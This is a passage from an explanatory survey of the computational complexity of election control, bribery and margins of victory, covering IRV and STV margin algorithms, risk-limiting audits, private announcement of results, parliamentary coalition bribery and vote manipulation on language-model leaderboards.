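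Adding candidates cannot make P a Condorcet winner, because any rival who already ties or beats P is still there. Deleting other candidates cannot unseat a Condorcet winner, who still beats everyone left. Adding a candidate can unseat the winner if the newcomer ties or beats them.

### Dividing an election into stages

The organiser may also be able to split the election into rounds. In a partition of the voters, two groups each choose a nominee by the same rule, and then everyone votes between the nominees. American party primaries work roughly like this when only party members vote. In a partition of the candidates, everyone votes in a preliminary round among some of the candidates. The winner then faces either the remaining candidates or the winner of a second preliminary round among them.

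An example from Hemaspaandra and colleagues, with the candidates renamed in capitals, has ten voters. Four rank C > A > B, three rank A > C > B, and three rank B > A > C. C wins under plurality. The organiser puts A's three supporters in one group with two of C's, and B's three in the other with C's remaining two. A wins the first group and B wins the second, which eliminates C. A then beats B in the final by seven votes to three.

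Researchers usually do not limit how many voters or candidates the organiser may assign to each part, so they have no count to minimise and ask only whether some partition produces the outcome the organiser wants.

How ties are treated in the preliminary rounds can decide who wins. Everyone who ties for first moves on to the final under the *ties-promote* convention, while none of them does under *ties-eliminate*. Suppose two voters rank A > B > C, two rank B > A > C, and one ranks C first. If C's supporter forms one group and the other four voters form the second, A and B tie and are both eliminated under ties-eliminate. C then wins, although four of the five voters rank C last.

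### Immune, vulnerable and resistant

A rule is *immune* to a type of control if that action can never produce the wanted change. The budget is then infinite unless the election already has the wanted result. If the action sometimes works, the rule is *vulnerable* when a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether it works in a given election, and *resistant* when that problem is NP-complete. For additions and deletions, the algorithms behind the vulnerability results below also find the minimum budget.

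Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick began this classification in 1992 with the constructive goal. Hemaspaandra and colleagues added the destructive goal and the two ways of handling ties:

| Type of control | Plurality, constructive | Plurality, destructive | Condorcet, constructive | Condorcet, destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding candidates | Resistant | Resistant | Immune | Vulnerable |
| Deleting candidates | Resistant | Resistant | Vulnerable | Immune |
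| Partitioning candidates | Resistant | Resistant | Vulnerable | Immune |
| Adding voters | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Resistant | Vulnerable |
| Deleting voters | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Resistant | Vulnerable |
| Partitioning voters, ties-eliminate | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Resistant | Vulnerable |
| Partitioning voters, ties-promote | Resistant | Resistant | Resistant | Vulnerable |

The last two rows are the same for the Condorcet rule because it never produces tied winners. Approval voting matches the Condorcet rule throughout, except that it is immune to constructive partition of candidates under ties-promote.

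Under the Condorcet rule, electing a candidate P by adding or deleting voters is hard because P must win several head-to-head contests, and each voter affects all of them. Unseating a Condorcet winner is easier because only one rival has to tie with the winner. The organiser can find the rival who loses to the winner by the smallest margin, then delete that many voters who prefer the winner to that rival.

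Ties matter so much under plurality because ties-eliminate lets at most one candidate through from each group, so an algorithm can check every possible pair of finalists. Under ties-promote, almost any set of candidates might reach the final, so the problem resembles choosing which candidates to add.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues use *hitting set*, which is NP-complete, to prove that this problem is hard. In hitting set, the task is to decide whether some k people include at least one member of every committee on a given list. In the proof, the people become possible candidates in a plurality election that already has two candidates, D and W. D is winning, and the organiser wants to stop D from winning.

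For each committee, 2(k + 1) voters rank its members first, in some order, and then D. For each person, two voters rank that person first and then W. Further voters support D or W in fixed numbers, large enough that none of the new candidates can win. If x people enter the race and u committees have no member in it, then

W's lead over D = 1 + 2k − 2x − 2(k + 1)u.

Every new candidate takes two votes from W. If no member of a committee enters the race, D keeps 2(k + 1) votes that its members would have taken. W falls behind D if even one committee has no member in the race, or if more than k people enter. W therefore overtakes D exactly when the new candidates number at most k and include a member of every committee, so a fast algorithm for this kind of control would also solve hitting set. With small adjustments, the same ballots also prove the other resistance results for destructive control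 of plurality.

### Mixing several kinds of change

*Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* studies an attacker who can add and delete candidates, add and delete voters, and change ballots in the same election. Each type of action can have its own limit, or all five can share one budget. An algorithm for separate limits also handles a shared budget, because it can be run on every possible division of the total. A budget of 20 actions can be divided among the five types in 10,626 ways, which is manageable.

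For plurality, Faliszewski and colleagues give a greedy procedure that combines adding voters, deleting voters and changing ballots. It adds as many of P's supporters as the limit allows, then repeatedly deletes one of the leading rival's supporters, and finally moves ballots from the leading rival to P. In the 100-ballot election, suppose C may gain 10 new voters and the organiser may delete 10 others. C then has 20 votes and each rival has 40, so C can win with 14 changed ballots instead of 24. If every action counts equally against a single budget, adding and deleting voters does not lower the minimum of 24, because changing a ballot always helps C at least as much as adding or deleting a voter.

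If a rule is resistant to one action, it is resistant to every mixture that includes that action, since the limits on the other actions may be zero. But a mixture can also be hard when each action alone is easy. Llull's original system had the members of a religious community elect one of themselves, so the list of candidates had to match the list of voters. An organiser who can add only voters, or only candidates, has at most one way to make the lists match and can check it quickly. An organiser who can add both must choose which people to bring in, a problem that Faliszewski and colleagues prove is NP-hard.

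Actions that fail alone can also succeed in combination. Suppose that, under approval voting, P has 50 approvals and a rival has 100. Adding another candidate never makes P win, and neither does any partition of the two existing candidates. But if the organiser adds a second rival with 100 approvals and puts both rivals in the same preliminary round, they tie. Under the ties-eliminate rule, both are eliminated and P wins.

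*Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections* (2024) reports that ranked pairs is resistant to every mixture of the five actions. The Schulze rule, which compares candidates through chains of head-to-head wins, is resistant to every mixture except adding and deleting candidates to unseat a winner. Mixtures become manageable when there are few candidates, for the same reason that bribery does. *Election Attacks with Few Candidates* (2014) notes that the mixed problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates for any rule that an integer program can express.

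### Leaderboards of language models

Public leaderboards for language models provide measured examples of these budgets. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical method that gives each model i a score θ_i and assumes that

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j))).

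The site picks the scores that make the recorded votes as likely as possible. A vote's pull on a score is the difference between the result and the probability predicted from the scores. If a model is expected to win 95% of its comparisons with a weak opponent, a win pulls its score up with a strength of 0.05, while a loss pulls it down with a strength of 0.95, 19 times as much. When two leading models have almost equal scores, a few upsets can decide which ranks first.

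A vote can also change the score of a model that wasn't in the comparison. If Y beats Z, Y's score rises, so earlier wins over Y indicate greater strength. The effect spreads to every model linked to Y or Z by a chain of comparisons.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change first place. They used historical records that the operators had released, not the live leaderboard. Their results for votes cast by people were:

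| Leaderboard | Votes dropped | Votes in the dataset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, dropping two votes moved one early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 ahead of another. The version that moved up had lost both votes to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. It had taken part in more comparisons than any other model in the dataset, so a shortage of votes does not explain the result. Dropping three votes changed which models were in the top five.

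These counts are upper limits on the deletion budget. Huang and colleagues recomputed the ranking after each removal, so the changes are certain, but their search is approximate and may miss a smaller set. The minimum for Chatbot Arena must be one or two. MT-bench was much harder to change, perhaps because it uses expert judges and 80 questions designed to separate the models. Removing 17 of 109,892 games also changed the top team in a basketball ranking of the same kind.

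In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated adding votes to a record of about 1.7 million, covering 129 models. They found that hundreds of strategically chosen votes could raise a model's position. Adding 20,000, a little over 1% of the record, raised models by about ten places on average, if the voter always knew which models had written the answers. Adding 100,000 ordinary votes from other people reduced the gain by only about one place. The models in the main experiments ranked well below the top, so these figures do not show how many added votes would change first place.

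Min and colleagues told the operators about the problem in September 2024. The site already had checks for bots and unusual voting patterns, and it discarded votes when an answer revealed which model had written it. The researchers also tested a filter that removes votes whose results are unlikely given the current scores. At its strictest setting, it reduced the gain from nine or ten places to six or seven. Such a filter could discard honest votes, including upsets like the two that decided first place in Huang and colleagues' data.

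## How is the margin found in ranked-choice elections, and what is it used for?

Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can find the margin of victory in every IRV election, or even estimate it well. Yet researchers have computed exact margins for more than a hundred recorded IRV elections, most of them in a few thousandths of a second. These margins are useful to election officials because the gap between the last two candidates can make a result look several times safer than it is.

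### Why the final round can mislead

An example from *Computing the Margin of Victory in IRV Elections* (Magrino, Rivest, Shen and Wagner, 2011) has 86 voters:

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | C | B | D |
| 21 | B | C | A | D |
| 10 | C | A | B | D |
| 10 | C | A | D | |
| 5 | D | B | C | A |

The count runs as follows:

| Candidate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
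|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 21 | 26 | 26 |
| C | 20 | 20 | |
| D | 5 | | |

If A beats B by 34 votes in the final round, changing 17 ballots would bring B level. Changing half the final gap, rounded up, is always enough to change an IRV winner. The change is to swap the winner and the runner-up on that many of the ballots that count for the winner in the final round. This can only raise the runner-up's total and lower the winner's, and the other candidates keep the same votes as long as both finalists remain. Either the original winner is eliminated early, or the same two candidates reach the final and tie.

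A much smaller change can be enough if it alters an earlier elimination. In this election, C would beat A by 46 votes to 40 in a final but is eliminated in the second round, with 20 votes to B's 26. Suppose three of the five D > B > C > A ballots become D > C. B and C then tie at 23. If the tie is broken against B, all 23 of B's ballots pass to C, who beats A. The margin of victory is therefore 3, although the final round alone would give 17, and the change takes no votes from A. This assumes that whoever changes the ballots can also settle ties, as *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* does throughout. Otherwise the margin is 4.

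The same thing happened in the New South Wales seat of Balmain in 2011. The Greens beat the Liberals by 19,141 votes to 16,664 in the final round, so half the gap was 1,239. One round earlier, the Greens had 14,584 votes and Labor had 13,809. Moving 388 ballots from the Greens to Labor would have eliminated the Greens instead, so the margin was at most 388.

Many jurisdictions order a recount when half the gap in the final round falls below a threshold. This rule worked in the Queensland seat of Fairfax in 2013, where half the gap was four votes. But it can miss a contest like Balmain, where the close decision came in an earlier round.

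### Searching over elimination orders

The integer programs described earlier handle IRV by taking each elimination order in turn. Magrino and colleagues do the same with a linear program, which finds the fewest ballot changes that would produce a given order. The margin is the smallest of these numbers over all the orders that end with a new winner. The program's main constraint is that the candidate eliminated in each round has no more votes than any other remaining candidate. This constraint is linear because fixing the order determines which candidate each ranking counts for in each round.

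Merging rankings that are counted identically under the chosen elimination order makes the program smaller. If the count eliminates A, then B, and elects C, a ballot ranked B > A > C is counted the same way as one ranked B > C. With ten candidates, merging leaves at most 1,024 kinds of ballot, compared with 3,628,800 complete rankings.

The number of elimination orders is a bigger obstacle. With four candidates, only 18 orders change the winner. The 2007 San Francisco mayoral election had 18 candidates, so there were about 6 × 10¹⁵ such orders.

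Magrino and colleagues avoid trying every elimination order by building each order backward from the last candidate standing. This works because IRV totals depend only on which candidates remain, not on the order in which the others were eliminated. To evaluate every order that ends with B eliminated, then A, and C winning, they delete D from all the ballots and solve the linear program for the other three candidates. The answer is a lower bound for every complete order with that ending, because any changes that produce the complete order also produce its ending in the smaller election.

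The search keeps track of the best solution so far, starting with half the final gap. It repeatedly takes the ending with the lowest bound and extends it by one candidate at the front. If an ending's bound is at least as large as the best solution, the search discards every order with that ending. Once no endings remain, the best solution is the margin. Computer scientists call this method *branch and bound*.

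This bound is weak at the start. An ending that names only the winner leaves a one-candidate election, where no votes need to change, so the bound is zero. *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* (Blom, Teague, Stuckey and Tidhar) introduces an additional bound that accounts for the candidates who must already have been eliminated.

Suppose candidate e must go out before candidate c, who is part of the ending. When e goes out, e has at least all of e's first-place votes, f(e). At that point, c can have at most t(c) votes, the number c would get if only e and the candidates in the ending remained. Each changed ballot can lower f(e) by one and raise t(c) by one, so the order needs at least

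(f(e) − t(c)) / 2

changes, rounded up. The algorithm calculates this for every such pair and keeps the largest result. It only has to count ballots, so it can often discard an ending without solving a linear program.

In the 86-ballot election, the bounds are as follows. "A, C" means that A goes out last and C wins.

| Ending | Deciding comparison | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|
| D | A has 40 first places, and only 5 ballots rank D above A | at least 18 |
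| B | A has 40 first places, and 26 ballots rank B above A | at least 7 |
| C | A has 40 first places, and 46 ballots rank C above A | at least 0 |
| D, C | A has 40 first places, and D has 5 votes against A and C | at least 18 |
| B, C | A has 40 first places, and C has 20 votes against A and B | at least 10 |
| A, C | B has 21 first places, and C has 20 votes against A and B | at least 1 |
| D, A, C | B has 21 first places, and D has 5 | at least 8 |

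The search starts with a best solution of 17 changes, so it discards the six orders in which D wins. It extends C, which has the lowest bound, and then A, C. That leads to D, A, C and to B, A, C, for which the linear program gives 3. Adding D at the front gives the complete order D, B, A, C, which still needs only three changes. Every other ending needs at least seven, so the margin is 3. The new algorithm solves five linear programs here, compared with 20 for the original.

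### Margins in recorded elections

Blom, Teague, Stuckey and Tidhar tested both algorithms on 29 American elections held between 2007 and 2014. The original algorithm solved 26 of them, each in at most 91 seconds, but could not finish the other three in 72 hours. The new one solved all 29, taking about five seconds on the slowest. It also solved all 93 lower-house contests in the 2015 New South Wales election in at most 0.035 seconds each, while the original needed almost six minutes for one of them.

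The margin equalled half the final gap in 26 of the 29 American elections and 89 of the 93 Australian ones. Four of the American elections had only two candidates, so the numbers had to agree. The seven exceptions were:

| Election | Candidates | Ballots | Half the final gap | Margin of victory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen city council, 2009 | 11 | 2,544 | 162 | 35 |
| Pierce County assessor, 2008 | 7 | 312,771 | 3,650 | 1,111 |
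| Oakland council district 3, 2012 | 7 | 26,761 | 684 | 386 |
| Lismore, 2015 | 6 | 47,208 | 1,173 | 209 |
| Maitland, 2015 | 6 | 47,933 | 5,446 | 4,012 |
| Ballina, 2015 | 7 | 47,865 | 1,267 | 1,130 |
| Willoughby, 2015 | 6 | 47,370 | 10,247 | 10,160 |

Half the final-round gap therefore usually equals the true margin, but it was more than five times the true margin in Lismore and more than four times in Aspen. Someone who sees only the final round cannot tell these elections from the others.

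The running time depends less on the number of candidates than on how many elimination orders are nearly possible. The new algorithm needed two linear programs for the 2013 Minneapolis mayoral election, which had 36 candidates, but 224 for Aspen's council election, which had 11. Most candidates in a large field have no realistic chance, so the search rules them out early.

The researchers also tried 261 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public collection of preference data, with a limit of 30 minutes each. The new algorithm failed to finish on ten of them and the original on 30. For those ten, the new algorithm still produced upper and lower bounds on the margin, which were at most nine votes apart in seven cases and between 22 and 789 apart in the other three.

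Before exact methods were this fast, researchers relied on bounds that can be computed in polynomial time. In 2011, David Cary proposed an upper bound based on the fewest vote changes that would eliminate the winner in some round. It gives the 388 votes in Balmain, but it misses the best plan in the 86-ballot election, where the smallest change eliminates B, and eliminating A before the final takes at least ten changes. Sarwate, Checkoway and Shacham (2013), in *Risk-limiting Audits and Nonplurality Elections*, computed lower bounds for 31 elections with known margins, and 18 of them were exact.

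*Simpler Than You Think* (2026) uses margins to compare elections before and after a switch to ranked-choice voting. The average margin was 9.2 percentage points lower in New York City's 2021 primaries than in 2017, and 11.4 points lower in Alaska's 2024 statewide elections than in 2020. The candidates also differed, so the voting rule may not explain the whole drop. *Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections* (2017) adapts the search to a chosen set of alternative winners, which helps when the aim is to change the balance of seats in a parliament.

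### Elections with several seats

The *single transferable vote* (STV) extends IRV to elections with several seats. Australia uses it for its Senate, and Ireland, Malta and Scotland use it too. A candidate wins a seat by reaching a *quota*, usually

quota = (number of ballots) / (number of seats + 1), rounded down, plus 1.

If a winner has more votes than the quota, the surplus passes to the voters' next choices. In one common version, all the winner's ballots move on, but each is now worth only

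(winner's votes − quota) / (winner's votes)

of what it was worth before. When nobody has a quota, the count eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes, as in IRV.

Blom, Ek and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Lower Bounding of Single Transferable Vote Election Margins*, give an example with three seats, 1,230 ballots and a quota of 308:

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | A | | |
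| 120 | B | A | C |
| 400 | C | D | |
| 350 | E | | |
| 110 | C | E | D |

C has 510 votes and wins the first seat. Each of C's ballots transfers at a value of 202/510, or about 0.396. E has already reached the quota and can't receive more votes, so D gets the whole surplus of 202. E wins the second seat. B is eliminated next, with 120 votes, and B's ballots bring A to 370 votes and the third seat.

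Moving 65 ballots from A to B would tie them at 185 votes each, behind D. A could then be eliminated, so the margin is at most 65. A search proves that no smaller change would alter the outcome.

Such proofs are much harder for STV than for IRV, because an STV candidate's total depends on the order in which others were elected or eliminated as well as on who is left. Surplus ballots skip candidates who already have a quota, and their value depends on the winner's total at the time. The search therefore can't evaluate the final rounds by deleting everyone else, and has to build each order of elections and eliminations forward from the first round. The linear program no longer works either, because changing a ballot can alter a winner's total and with it the value of every ballot transferred from that winner, so the conditions involve products of unknown quantities.

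There are also more outcomes to consider. *Towards Computing the Margin of Victory in STV Elections* (Blom, Stuckey and Teague, 2017) counts n! orders for n candidates and multiplies by the number of ways to fill the seats, which gives about 2.8 × 10²¹ outcomes for 20 candidates and three seats. It was the first paper to compute STV margins, but it found exact values only for some small elections. For larger ones, it used a simplified calculation that gives a lower bound on the margin. A 2019 version of the method could find exact margins only for elections with two seats.

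In one of their two main improvements to the lower bounds, Blom, Ek and colleagues narrowed the range of values a ballot could have after passing through an elected candidate. The earlier method allowed any value from 0 to 1. In the example, E could therefore have up to 460 votes after C's election, because all 110 ballots listing E second could count at full value. The new method uses their actual value of 0.396, which lowers E's maximum to about 394. Narrower ranges let the search discard more orders.

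The other improvement accounts for changes needed later in the count. The earlier method gave a bound of zero after C and E won their seats, because they also did so in the real count. But to change the result from there, B or D must replace A. A has at least 250 votes, while D can have at most 202 votes that rank it ahead of A, and B has fewer. At least 24 ballots must therefore change, half of the 48-vote difference between A and D.

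The researchers compared the two methods on 230 recorded contests, including 200 three- or four-seat contests from the 2022 Scottish council elections. They allowed three hours for each run. The new method was faster and often gave tighter lower bounds. In small elections, it also found the exact margin more often than the old method did.

Any set of ballot changes that alters the outcome gives an upper bound on the margin. One program, ConcreteSTV, searches for such changes by altering ballots and recounting them to see whether somebody else wins a seat. Upper and lower bounds can be useful even when they are far apart. If the lower bound is 500 and the upper bound is 900, then 400 wrong ballots could not have changed the result, while some set of 900 could. It is unknown whether 700 could.

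### How many ballots should an audit check?

A *risk-limiting audit* checks a reported result using randomly drawn paper ballots. If the result is wrong, the audit must have at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, of correcting it. The *risk limit*, α, is the maximum chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong result, which is 5% in this example.

The margin gives a simple sample size when each paper ballot has a matching electronic record. Suppose an election has n ballots and the electronic records give a margin of M. If the reported winner is wrong, at least M records must be wrong, since fewer errors could not change the winner. An auditor who draws k ballots at random, returning each one before drawing the next, then has a chance of at most (1 − M/n)^k of finding no errors. To keep this chance at or below α, the auditor needs

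k ≥ ln(1/α) / −ln(1 − M/n), which is about (n/M) ln(1/α) when M is small compared with n.

If the sample contains errors, the auditor draws more ballots, and may end up counting them all by hand.

In Aspen's council election, n is 2,544 and M is 35, so a 5% risk limit requires 217 draws. An auditor who mistook 162, half the final gap, for the margin would draw only 46. If 35 records were wrong, 46 draws would miss all of them about 53% of the time, more than ten times the intended risk.

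A lower bound on the margin can safely replace M in this formula, though the sample will be larger. Halving M roughly doubles the number of draws. Without individual electronic records to compare, the auditor has to estimate the candidates' totals from the sample, and halving the margin roughly quadruples the sample size.

Current audits of IRV elections avoid computing the exact margin. They test a short list of statements about the ballots that together prove the reported winner won. For the 86-ballot election, four statements are enough:

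1. A has more first places than there are ballots ranking D above A (40 to 5).
2. A has more first places than there are ballots ranking B above A (40 to 26).
3. B has more first places than D (21 to 5).
4. When only A, B and C remain, B has more votes than C (26 to 20).

The first two statements show that A always outlasts B and D, so only C could beat A. For C to win, B and D would have to go out before A. The third statement shows that B doesn't go out first, and the fourth shows that B doesn't go out second if D goes first, so C cannot win.

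Each statement compares two totals, so an auditor can test it like a contest between two candidates. The closest comparison largely determines the sample size. Here it is 26 to 20, which three changed ballots would turn into a tie, so this list of statements should not require a larger sample than the exact margin does. Other lists may contain closer comparisons than necessary, so auditors use software to look for a list that is easy to check. San Francisco tried this approach in a pilot audit of its 2019 election for district attorney.

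### Could lost or invalid ballots have changed the result?

In 2013 Western Australia elected six senators by STV. During a recount, officials found that 1,375 ballots they had verified earlier were missing. The result was overturned and the state voted again in 2014. Blom, Stuckey and Teague point out that a margin above 1,375 would have shown that the missing ballots could not change the outcome, and the repeat election might have been unnecessary. A smaller margin would have shown only that some set of 1,375 ballots could change the outcome, not that the missing ones did.

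When ballots are missing, a better measure is the minimum number of added ballots that would change the winner. For IRV, *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* finds this number by changing the linear program so that ballots can be added but not removed, and by no longer halving the bounds. In Lismore, 417 added ballots could have changed the winner, although the final two candidates were 2,345 votes apart.

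Officials who know how many ballots are missing don't need the exact margin. If 300 are missing, the search can start with 301 as its best solution and discard any option that needs 301 or more ballots. If it finds no option that needs fewer, the missing ballots can't change the result.

When invalid votes have been counted, the relevant margin is the smallest number of deletions that could change the winner. Australian polling places used to keep separate printed lists of voters, so someone could vote at several of them, and the electoral commission investigated almost 19,000 cases of multiple voting in the 2013 federal election. Officials can discover how many extra votes there were, but not which ballots they were, so they would need the deletion margin for each seat. This margin can be lower than the number of additions needed to change the winner. For the 2014 Oakland mayoral election,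 *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* reports that 18,283 deletions were enough, compared with 20,402 additions.

### How large a margin does private publication need?

Even announcing only the winner can reveal something about individual votes, because someone who knows every ballot but one may be able to work out part of the last. *Differential privacy* limits this by adding randomness to the announcement. A method is ε-differentially private if changing any single ballot changes the probability of each possible announcement by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy but makes the method more likely to announce the wrong winner in a close election.

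Hillebrand and colleagues studied how large the margin must be for the announcement to be reliable. If a trusted organisation, the *curator*, holds all the ballots, it can use a standard method called the exponential mechanism. The true winner gets a score of 0 and every other possible announcement gets −M, where M is the margin. The curator then chooses an announcement at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(ε × score / 2). One changed ballot can alter M by at most 1, which keeps the method private. With m candidates, it announces the true winner with probability at least 1 − γ whenever

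M ≥ (2/ε) ln((m + 1)/γ) + 1.

This formula does not depend on the number of voters. With 11 candidates, ε = 1 and a 1% chance of error, a margin of 16 is enough. Even the Aspen council election, with a margin of 35, could meet this standard.

No private method can do much better under a majority-consistent rule, which elects any candidate whom more than half the voters rank first. Suppose 2t voters all rank X first, so the margin is at least t. Changing all 2t ballots could make any other candidate the unanimous favourite, and the method would then have to announce that candidate with probability at least 1 − γ. Privacy limits how much 2t changes can alter a probability, so in the original election the method must already announce each of the other m − 1 candidates with probability at least (1 − γ)e^(−2tε). These probabilities can add up to at most γ, so t must be at least on the order of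 ln(m/γ)/ε.

Without a trusted curator, each voter has to randomise their own message before sending it, and the required margin under plurality grows roughly with √n. Suppose a million people choose between two candidates, and each reports their true choice with probability 3/4 and the other candidate with probability 1/4. The errors partly cancel, leaving the estimate of a candidate's total with a standard deviation of about 866 votes. Announcing the right winner 99% of the time requires a margin of about 2,000. With a trusted curator, a margin of 12 is enough at the same level of privacy.

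Other rules can require more, because voters must report more than a first choice. These are the margins that Hillebrand and colleagues' methods need, ignoring constants, logarithmic factors in the last two columns, and the effect of ε and γ:

| Rule | Trusted curator | No curator, one message per voter | No curator, several rounds of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | log m | √n | √n |
| Plurality with runoff | log m | m√n | √n |
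| Condorcet rule | log m | m√n | √(mn) |
| Maximin | log m | m√n | m√n |
| IRV | log m | 2^(m/2) √n | m²√n |

For IRV, a single message has to cover every set of candidates that might remain, and the number of these sets roughly doubles with each extra candidate. With several rounds of messages, voters only have to report their favourite among the candidates who actually remain.

The log m threshold for IRV assumes that the curator can compute the margin. Hillebrand and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time private method can match this guarantee in every IRV election unless fast randomised algorithms exist for all NP problems. The problem is hard only when the method must be private, accurate and fast at once. A curator who doesn't need privacy can count an IRV election quickly without computing the margin, and one with unlimited time could publish the winner privately.

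## What is the budget when a parliament, committee or set of projects is chosen?

When an election fills several places at once, a briber may want a particular candidate to get a place, or may only need some current member to lose one. In a parliament, the usual concern is whether a party or coalition has a majority, and many different combinations of seats would give it one.

### Parliaments elected by district

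In the lower houses of Australia's parliaments, each district elects one member by IRV. A ballot counts only in its own district, so the budget for changing several seats is the sum of their separate budgets. If a majority takes T seats and a party holds W, the party must lose W − T + 1 seats to lose its majority. Changing the seats it won by the smallest margins requires the fewest vote changes.

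Suppose five districts of 1,000 voters each use plurality, and ties go against A:

| Seat | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C | Changes to unseat A | Changes to elect B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 420 | 180 | 400 | 10 | 154 |
| 2 | 450 | 410 | 140 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 500 | 380 | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 600 | 300 | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| 5 | 250 | 700 | 50 | | 0 |

A holds four seats and needs three for a majority, so a briber must take two of them to end A's majority. Seats 1 and 2 require the fewest changed ballots, 30 in total, and taking them would leave A and B with two seats each and C with one. If the briber wants a majority for B, seat 1 is a poor choice because C is second there. The briber must then change at least 80 ballots, in seats 2 and 3. A leads B by 250 votes across the five districts, so it would take 125 switches just to level their totals.

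*Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections* applies this method to the 2015 election in New South Wales. The Liberal–National coalition won 54 of the 93 seats, with 46% of first preferences to Labor's 34%. A majority requires 47 seats, so the coalition would have had to lose eight to fall short. The margins in its eight closest seats ranged from 189 ballots in East Hills to 2,902 in Holsworthy and totalled 10,398, about 0.23% of the 4.56 million votes cast.

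Putting another side in power would have taken more changed ballots. Labor needed 13 extra seats for its own majority, which would have taken 22,746 changes. Labor and the Greens together needed ten, which would have taken 16,349. These totals use each seat's constructive budget instead of its margin. In the seat of Sydney, for example, 2,864 changed ballots could have unseated the winner, but the runner-up was an independent, and electing Labor would have taken 5,583.

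The figure of 10,398 applies only if someone can choose the seats and direct every change. The same number of errors spread evenly over the 93 districts would come to about 112 in each, fewer than the 189 needed in the coalition's closest seat.

### Coalitions in party-list parliaments

Many countries give parties seats in proportion to their national vote. Often no party wins a majority, so a briber may care more about a coalition's total than about any one party. Barr, Aumann and Kraus (2025), in *Bribery for Coalitions in Parliamentary Elections*, study the cost of bringing an agreed coalition up to a target share of the seats, ignoring the rounding to whole seats. The briber may also want a favoured party to have a certain share of the coalition's votes.

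A coalition's share of the seats can depend on whether there is an *electoral threshold*, a minimum share of the vote that a party needs to enter parliament. In an example from the paper, 35 people vote for X, 15 for Y and 50 for Z, and X and Y form the coalition. With no threshold, the coalition has half the seats. With a 20% threshold, Y's votes no longer count, and the coalition's share falls to 35 out of 85, about 41%.

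Moving five votes from Z to Y brings Y up to the threshold and gives the coalition 55%. Moving five votes from X to Y adds no votes to the coalition, but it also works because the 15 votes Y already had now count. If X's supporters ask for 1 unit each and Z's for 2, the second plan is the cheapest, at 5 units, but it leaves X with only 60% of the coalition's votes. If the briber wants X to have at least 61%, the cheapest plan is to buy three of X's voters and two of Z's, for 7 units.

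When the briber pays for whole ballots, the minimum is quick to compute even with a threshold. A bribed voter will vote for any party, so the briber can decide whom to buy before deciding where to send the votes. The algorithm processes the parties one at a time, recording in a table the lowest cost of reaching each combination of a few totals, such as the number of voters bought and the number of opposition votes that still count. No total exceeds the number of voters, so the table stays manageable.

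The results for swap prices are less favourable. Barr, Aumann and Kraus also consider *coalition-shift bribery*, in which only the coalition's parties may move up a voter's ranking. They cover parliaments that allocate seats by first choices and parliaments that allocate them by Borda points:

| Type of bribery | First choices, no threshold | First choices, threshold | Borda, no threshold | Borda, threshold |
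|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole ballots | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Swaps | Polynomial time | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Coalition shifts | Polynomial time | NP-hard | Polynomial time | NP-hard |

When only first choices count and there is no electoral threshold, a vote for one coalition partner is as good as a vote for another. For each voter, the briber finds the lowest cost of securing a vote for each of three groups: the favoured party, the other coalition partners and the opposition. Dividing the voters among these groups at the lowest total cost is then a minimum-cost flow problem.

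With a threshold, it matters which coalition party gets each vote, because votes for a party that falls short are wasted. In the hardness proof, half the voters are too expensive to win over, and the coalition needs half of the votes that count. The briber must therefore win over all the remaining voters and waste none of their votes. The briber can afford to move each of them only to one of three small coalition parties. Each small party can attract exactly four of these voters and needs four votes to pass the threshold. So the briber has to choose parties whose groups of four include each of these voters exactly once, which is another exact-cover problem. Bribery for whole ballots avoids this because a bought voter can go to whichever party is short of votes. When the briber is promoting a single party, swap and shift bribery stay easy even with a threshold.

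Barr, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Coalition Tactics*, extend the work to control, with seats allocated by first choices. The cheapest set of voters to add or delete is quick to compute, with or without a threshold. Adding or deleting parties is harder to plan, as an example with 75 voters shows. The coalition consists of P, C1 and C2, and the opposition of O1 and O2:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice |
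|---|---|---|
| 20 | P | O1 |
| 10 | C1 | O1 |
| 20 | O1 | C1 |
| 20 | O2 | C2 |
| 5 | O1 | P |

The threshold is 15%, so C1's ten votes do not count, and the coalition has 20 of the 65 counted votes (31%). The organiser wants the coalition to have at least half the counted votes, and P to have at least half of the coalition's. Deleting O1, the largest opposition party, raises the coalition to 73% but leaves P with 45% of the coalition's votes. Deleting O2 instead brings C2 into parliament with 20 votes. The coalition then has 62% of the counted votes, and P has exactly half of the coalition's.

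When there is no threshold and no favoured party, a coalition cannot gain votes by deleting one of its own parties or adding an opposition party. Every other version of party control is W[1]-hard or W[2]-hard, so a small limit on the number of parties added or deleted probably does not allow a fast algorithm. Several of the proofs use the problem of finding k people who all know one another. Some voters rank two small parties above P, and P gains their votes only if the organiser deletes both. With k deletions, P can gain enough votes only if every pair of deleted parties shares such a voter.

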